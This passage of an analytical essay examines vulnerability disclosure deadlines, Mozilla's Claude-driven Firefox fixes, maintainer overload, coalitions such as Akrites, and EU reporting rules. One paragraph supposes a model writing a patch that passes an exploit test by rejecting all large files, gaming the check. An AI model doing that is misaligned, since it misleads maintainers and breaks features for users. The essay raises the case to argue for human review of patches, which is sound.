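
Users bear much of the risk when a fix is slow to reach them. *How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026), published a month before the new policy, describes testing and delivery as the main limits on emergency patches. A bad update can leave a phone unable to start or to receive the next update, so vendors often release patches to a few users first and watch for trouble. Many devices check for updates only at intervals, and some patches take effect only after a restart. Administrators who installed the PHP2Shell fix but didn't restart the web server were still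 running the old code.

Under Full 30, a vendor that needs 25 days to write and test a patch leaves its users five days to install it before the details become public. Milenkovic points out that patching once a month is now too slow to keep ahead of disclosure. The problem is worse for flaws in components. When a phone's chip has a flaw, the chip maker, the phone maker and the phone's owner all have to act within the same 30 days.

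Project Zero answers that attackers may find the flaw anyway, so vendors need a way to protect people before a full patch arrives. Some can switch off a feature from their own servers, as Apple did with FaceTime group calls in 2019 after people discovered that callers could eavesdrop. The vendor can test the app with the feature off in advance, so it doesn't have to send out untested code. This works well for an app on a modern phone, but much less well for a water plant's pump controller that has no connection to its maker, so Anthropic's separate timetable for critical infrastructure seems right. Project Zero has no such category and would have to treat the controller as one of its rare exceptions.

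### Should severity set the date?

Anthropic gives maintainers 15 more days for less serious flaws, while Project Zero gives every flaw the same time. A vendor may reasonably decide to live with a minor bug, but Silvanovich argues that severity affects how much damage a flaw can do, not how likely attackers are to find it.

She is probably right that severity is a poor guide to the chance of discovery, although attackers may search harder where they expect valuable flaws. But the expected harm also depends on how much damage a flaw can do. In the middle row of the table, waiting 45 days instead of 30 raises the chance of rediscovery by about 10 percentage points. That increase matters much more if the flaw lets a stranger take over a server than if it makes a program crash. Since a maintainer's time is limited, it makes sense to fix the server flaw first.

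Publishing an unpatched flaw also does more damage when the flaw is severe. This complicates Anthropic's position, which gives the most severe flaws the shortest deadline. Shorter deadlines for severe flaws therefore make sense only if maintainers respond by fixing those flaws first. Anthropic's patch counts from May suggest that they do.

Ratings are also easy to dispute. Anthropic generally defers to the maintainer when they disagree, so a maintainer who rates a flaw as medium instead of high gains 15 days. Most would rate flaws honestly, but maintainers already rate far fewer of Claude's findings as high or critical than Claude does. An accurate rating of a single flaw can also mislead, because, as O'Brien reports, AI models can combine several low-severity flaws into a serious attack. Project Zero avoids these disputes, and with several new flaws a week per product, it may not have time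 for them.

The disagreement matters less in practice because Project Zero reports only flaws it considers substantial, and nearly all of those would probably fall into Anthropic's 30-day group. Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic's deadline for serious flaws is ahead of Project Zero's schedule. For most of 2027, the same serious flaw will get 30 days if Anthropic reports it and 60 if Project Zero does.

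## Getting fixes written and installed

A shorter deadline protects users only if somebody can write, test and release the fix in time. Mozilla's Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview had found. By late May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to open-source projects, which had patched 97 of them. Firefox is also open source, but Mozilla pays staff to work on it, searched for the flaws itself and decides when to release new versions.

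### How Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one release

According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), earlier models such as GPT-4 raised too many false alarms to be practical at scale. In February, Anthropic sent Mozilla a batch of real bugs. After fixing them, Mozilla built a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The harness makes the model check each suspected bug by writing a test case and running it against Firefox. If nothing breaks, the harness can discard the suspected bug before an engineer spends time on it.

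Mozilla ran many copies of this system at once, each searching one file. The results then went through roughly the same steps as any other security bug:

1. Staff and software compare the finding with known bugs and remove duplicates.
2. Staff rate its severity, largely from the kind of crash it causes.
3. One engineer writes a patch, others review and test it.
4. Release managers decide which version will carry it.

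Mozilla saves a lot of work at the second step because it generally doesn't build an exploit to see whether an attacker could use a bug. It assumes certain memory errors are exploitable and fixes them. It rated 180 of the 271 flaws high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Some of the 180 may be useless to attackers, and even a usable one often gets them only as far as the sandbox, the restricted process in which Firefox runs a website's code. But a team that can ship its own fixes loses little by repairing a harmless bug.

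Mozilla still needed code from more than 100 people to fix 423 security bugs in April, including bugs found by other methods. In a typical month of 2025, it fixed 20 to 30. The contributors averaged about four fixes each, on top of the triage and testing, and Mozilla mentions long days.

Mozilla published the internally found bugs in three CVE records, which together cover 316 bugs, including the 271. This grouping saves its staff from writing hundreds of separate notices, but it also means that the number of CVE records can be a poor measure of such work.

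The account comes from Mozilla, but outsiders can check part of it because Mozilla made twelve of the bug reports public. One describes a 15-year-old bug and another a 20-year-old one.

According to Mozilla's logs, the model repeatedly tried and failed to escape Firefox's sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects take their behaviour. Researchers had escaped this way several times, and Mozilla had responded with a design change that removed the need for a series of patches: it made the prototypes in Firefox's privileged process unchangeable by default.

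### Maintainers who did not ask for the reports

Maintainers' complaints have changed. In January, Daniel Stenberg ended curl's paid bug bounty because of a flood of worthless AI-written reports, but by spring many of the reports were accurate. Anthropic reports that models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding vulnerabilities, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

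Accurate reports take longer to deal with than false ones because somebody has to fix the bug. The OpenSSL team used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and was getting about 70 by August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. If each took half a day to check, checking alone would have grown from under five working days a month to 35, more than one person working full-time could do.

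Many of the flaw reports are also duplicates. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Linux creator Linus Torvalds complained in May that people running the same AI tools kept sending the same flaws to the kernel's private security list. He said the list had become nearly impossible to manage. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

Secrecy adds to the work of releasing a fix. *How we classify security issues*, from the open-source email server project Cyrus IMAP, explains that an embargoed release requires a CVE number, private work to adapt the fix to older versions, and same-day publication by everyone who distributes the software. A routine minor release takes a small fraction of that effort. If the project put every reported defect under embargo, it would have no time for anything else. Mozilla avoids much of this work for bugs in its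 own software because it needs few outsiders to cooperate in shipping the fixes.

### Akrites

On 25 June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, announced a shared response team called Akrites. The founders include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Citi, JPMorganChase, Ericsson, Vodafone and several security companies. Each member lends one to ten engineers and pays a fee based on its membership tier, according to *Linux Foundation's Akrites to Go Live in September* (Poireault, 2026).

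Akrites is for critical, widely used open-source software, but the announcement does not define "critical" or say who decides. It is therefore unclear whether a small, little-known library would qualify before people discover that thousands of products contain it.

Akrites is supposed to take in each report, remove duplicates and check that the flaw is real, prepare a fix, and coordinate publication. Francis Perron, who directs the response team, wrote in August that by default Akrites would have a patch ready before any disclosure and would not just pass on raw findings. He also promised to involve maintainers early in writing fixes. It is not entirely clear how Akrites would do both, since maintainers can't help fix a flaw they haven't heard about. Presumably it would tell them privately once it had confirmed the flaw.

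The last stage overlaps with a private list that Linux distributions already have, where projects share fixes shortly before publication. The Dirty Frag details were sent to this list. Oracle's Alan Coopersmith pointed out that the list is used only after a project has a fix, and hoped that Akrites would use it instead of creating another. Perron replied that his team was already looking into this.

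Some open-source developers were suspicious of Akrites. Eli Schwartz, a Gentoo developer, had heard that it would declare itself "maintainer of last resort" and publish its own version if a project didn't fix its software fast enough. According to the announcement, which David Wheeler quoted in reply, Akrites will send fixes back to each project and take over only where a critical package has no active maintainer. That is reassuring, but it doesn't settle how long a volunteer can be silent before Akrites considers the project abandoned.

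By August, Akrites had a first draft of its tools, built around VINCE, a system that Carnegie Mellon University developed for coordinating disclosures. The tools use language models to help spot duplicate reports and write patches. Akrites's technology chief, Christopher Robinson, told Poireault that he had already received thousands of reports and estimated that 30% were duplicates. Members' experts were still testing the platform, and he expected it to start taking automated reports in September.

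There seems to be no public confirmation that it did, nor any count of fixes. The 30% figure still suggests the idea is sound. If 30% of 1,000 reports were duplicates, having a shared team sort them once would spare maintainers about 300 reports.

### Who knows about a flaw before the public does

Akrites' *We All Depend on Open Source. We Will Defend It Together*, an open letter from the founders, acknowledges that each additional party holding an unpatched flaw raises the odds of a leak. If about 20 founding members each lent one to ten engineers, the team would have 20 to 200 people. Suppose everyone on the team knows about every flaw, and each person has a one in 10,000 chance of leaking any given one, a number invented for illustration. About 0.2% of flaws would leak with 20 people, and about 2%, or 60 out of every 3,000, with 200. Akrites should therefore limit each report to the few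 people working on it. The letter promises confidentiality but doesn't explain who may see what.

A leak can also force disclosure of a flaw before patches are ready. If details of an embargoed flaw leak, Red Hat ends the embargo and discloses the flaw immediately so that its customers know about the risk.

Jonathan Corbet, who edits the Linux news site LWN, doubts that the secrecy is worthwhile. He argues that a flaw language models can find isn't secret, and that treating it as secret may only delay the fix. Others replied that once the easy bugs are gone, only someone who knows the project can get useful findings from even the best models, and that a short private period lets maintainers look for similar mistakes. Those replies support a short embargo for difficult flaws more strongly than one for every flaw. The chance that others will find the same flaw is also the main argument for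 the shorter deadlines.

Large members could benefit from early knowledge of a flaw even if nobody leaks it. A bank whose engineer helps fix a library learns early that the library is vulnerable, and could take an exposed server offline while a smaller competitor keeps running the same code. Neither the announcement nor the letter states whether members may use what their engineers learn.

Athena, a coalition that the security company Chainguard launched in June, is designed to give its members fixes early. Members pool flaws they have found, Chainguard patches them privately, and members can use the repaired versions before the public or, apparently, the original project's developers know about the flaws. Infosecurity Magazine reports Chainguard's claim that Athena had processed more than 40,000 vulnerabilities by early July, though the number fixed may be lower.

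Athena's early protection can also reach non-members. Akamai, a web security company, tested its filters against flaws that Chainguard had shared and told customers that they were already protected against the ones it could test. But any employee of a member who gets a repaired version early can work out the flaw by comparing it with the public version, so sharing fixes early also lets more people learn about the flaws.

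Firms that join one of these programs also tend to join others. JPMorganChase was a launch partner in Glasswing, helped found Akrites and Athena, and is an early adopter of Lightwell, a paid repair service from IBM and Red Hat. The bank also depends on a great deal of open-source code and contributes people and money, so its early access isn't simply a privilege, but firms that cannot spare an engineer miss out.

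### Funding and tools

| Support | Amount | What it is for | Known results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-Omega, a Linux Foundation fund | Not stated | Seed money for Akrites | None yet |
| Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund | $35 million in credits | Patching, automation and safer designs | None yet |
| Anthropic's OSS Scanner | Free scans | Finding flaws and suggesting fixes | 85 of 97 early findings met Anthropic's disclosure criteria |
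| OpenAI's Patch the Planet | Not stated at the Akrites launch | Experts who help maintainers check issues and land fixes | None in that announcement |
| IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell | $5 billion and 20,000 engineers | Fixes for business customers' software versions | No count of fixes reported |

Anthropic is starting its fund with a few large pilot grants. It wants to pay for patching and for designs that resist whole classes of attack, as Firefox's unchangeable templates do. In August it promised details of the first recipients within weeks, but it doesn't seem to have published any.

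The fund provides credits for using Claude, which can pay for a model to write a patch but not for a maintainer to take a day off work and review it. Anthropic gave much less in cash, donating $4 million to open-source security organisations. Cash would probably do more for projects that are mainly short of people's time.

OSS Scanner has a similar problem. Anthropic accepts mainly established projects with a critical role in infrastructure or security, and does not recommend the service to overloaded maintainers, who need some other kind of help. The service does give its users sensible controls. According to Help Net Security, maintainers can specify which inputs to treat as hostile, how to rate severity and what kind of patch they would find useful, and they can pause the reports.

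Google has offered OSS-Fuzz, a free automated testing service, since 2016, and it inspired OSS Scanner, according to Engadget's *Anthropic now offers a free vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*. OSS-Fuzz feeds programs large amounts of unusual input to make them crash. Like OSS Scanner, it mainly gives maintainers more bugs to fix.

Lightwell has by far the largest budget and employs people to write fixes. A customer reports a flaw in the version of a package it runs. Red Hat checks the flaw, adapts a patch to that version, agrees the fix with the original project and supplies a signed copy for the customer to install. The fix could also help the wider public when the project adopts it. IBM offers a less tailored version of the service free to more than 185 research universities and 100 nongovernmental organisations. However, the tailored service was open only to founding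 partners over the summer, and its work depends on what customers run, not on which maintainers are struggling.

In July, the US government launched its own programme, Gold Eagle, to build a clearinghouse for flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure. If all these programmes succeed, a maintainer may have to deal with several organisations that each promise to be the single point of contact.

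### Patches written by models

Models could relieve the shortage of programmers by writing fixes as well as finding flaws. Anthropic says many of Glasswing's partners already use Mythos Preview this way. Yet neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have published how many model-written patches maintainers accept, how many they have to rewrite, or how many fail or introduce new flaws.

The available numbers don't fill this gap. Claude Security's customers patched 2,100 flaws, but that total leaves out the suggestions people rejected. Mozilla describes people writing and reviewing the Firefox patches but doesn't give the models' share of that work. OSS Scanner gave curl harmful advice, but one bad suggestion isn't enough to estimate a failure rate.

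A working exploit makes both a bug report and its patch easier to check. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that an engineer can confirm a report immediately if an exploit is attached. The same exploit can then test the patch, since it should work before the patch and fail afterwards. But this test shows only that the patch blocks that exploit. An attacker might reach the same flaw another way, or the patch might break a feature that the exploit doesn't use.

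A model might stop an attack by rejecting every file larger than one megabyte. This patch would pass a test that checks only whether the exploit fails, but users could no longer use larger files. A maintainer would see the problem at once, which is a good reason for Claude Security's rule that a person must approve each patch. The rule also means that patches must still wait for a reviewer, even if they are written faster.

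Anthropic could measure the quality of its suggested patches without asking maintainers to fill in forms. It attaches patches to some reports and already uses Claude to look for the fixes that projects release. It could compare the two and publish how often projects used its patch unchanged, edited it or wrote their own, and how many of those fixes needed another repair within 90 days. Until someone publishes figures like these, it is hard to know whether model-written patches save maintainers much time.

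### From release to installation

Akrites' founders promise to judge their success by how many patches users install, not by how many the projects publish. This is the right measure, because a patch protects only the systems it is installed on, but the data is hard to collect. A browser maker can count how many copies of each version contact its update server, but the maintainers of a library usually can't tell which products contain it or whether the owners have updated them.

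Good public data on how quickly users installed the patches of 2026 is hard to find. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after releasing a fix, to protect people who are slow to update, which suggests that some users take months to install one. Routers and factory controllers probably need that precaution more than browsers do.

There is better evidence on how quickly attackers act. iTnews' *Silverstripe patches critical flaws that let attackers take over CMS sites* reports that Australia's cyber security agency had previously seen most exploitation happen within two weeks of a patch or advice appearing, and some within 48 hours. In September, attackers were using a critical flaw in JFrog Artifactory, a server where companies store software components, days after its disclosure. *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Exploited Days After Disclosure* (Ahmed,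 2026) reports that they used it to obtain administrator tokens.

Organisations that install updates on a fixed schedule can take anywhere from a day to a full cycle to install a patch, depending on when in the cycle it appears.

| Update schedule | Still unpatched after 48 hours | Still unpatched after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every 30 days | 93% | 53% |
| Every 7 days | 71% | None |

Moving from monthly to weekly updates therefore removes most of the exposure to attackers who take two weeks, but much less of the exposure to those who take two days. The calculation assumes that every installation works the first time. It also ignores organisations that time their updates to follow the vendor's releases, such as a company that updates the day after Microsoft's monthly release. To defend against the fastest attacks, an organisation needs an emergency procedure or protection other than the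 patch.

In November, Silverstripe, which makes open-source software for running websites, told users five days ahead to reserve developers' time for a release, then published fixes for two critical flaws in ten versions of its software. For sites that could not update at once, it suggested switching off a risky setting where possible and restricting access to the administration pages, but warned that these steps did not replace the update. Such advance notice takes little effort and reveals less to attackers than a patch does, though it does show them where to look.

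The number of patches makes it harder to install them quickly. According to a software company's press statement quoted in Mint's *eMudhra fixes emBridge security flaw after CERT-In warns of file-system metadata exposure*, Oracle's October update contained 1,283 patches and Microsoft's November update contained more than 1,000. An administrator who spent ten minutes on each Oracle patch would need more than five working weeks. Nobody runs every Oracle product, so the actual workload is smaller, but it includes working out which patches apply.

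### What the EU now requires

The reporting duties in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act took effect on 11 September 2026, as TNW (2026) noted. The Act covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. As enacted in 2024, it requires a manufacturer that learns of attackers exploiting a flaw in its product to send three reports to a national response team and to the EU agency ENISA:

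- an early warning within 24 hours
- a fuller notification within 72 hours, with general information about the flaw and any measures taken
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available

The manufacturer must also inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. Similar deadlines apply to severe security incidents, with the final report due within a month. Breaking these rules can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

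If a router maker learns at 9 a.m. on a Monday that attackers are using a flaw in its routers, it has to send the early warning by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, even if it doesn't yet know how to fix the flaw. Under voluntary disclosure rules, it could have stayed silent until a researcher's deadline forced it to speak. The authorities can now warn other countries and organisations sooner. Reporting an unpatched flaw means more people know about it, but the attackers already do.

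The reporting duty covers few of the flaws AI models find, because it starts only when someone exploits one. Garrity knew of attacks on two of the 442 catalogued flaws he attributed to Anthropic. Manufacturers of products with the other 440 would have had nothing to report, whether or not they had released a fix. The rules also set no deadline for a patch and can't make a customer install it.

Volunteers who develop open-source software outside any business are mostly exempt, and foundations that support such projects have lighter duties and face no fines. But if attackers exploit a library used in 50 manufacturers' products, all 50 have to file reports, and many will probably ask the library's maintainer for details on the same day.

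Most of the Act's other rules apply from December 2027. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component will then have to report it to the maintainer and share the code for any fix it has written. A fix should help an overloaded maintainer more than another report would.
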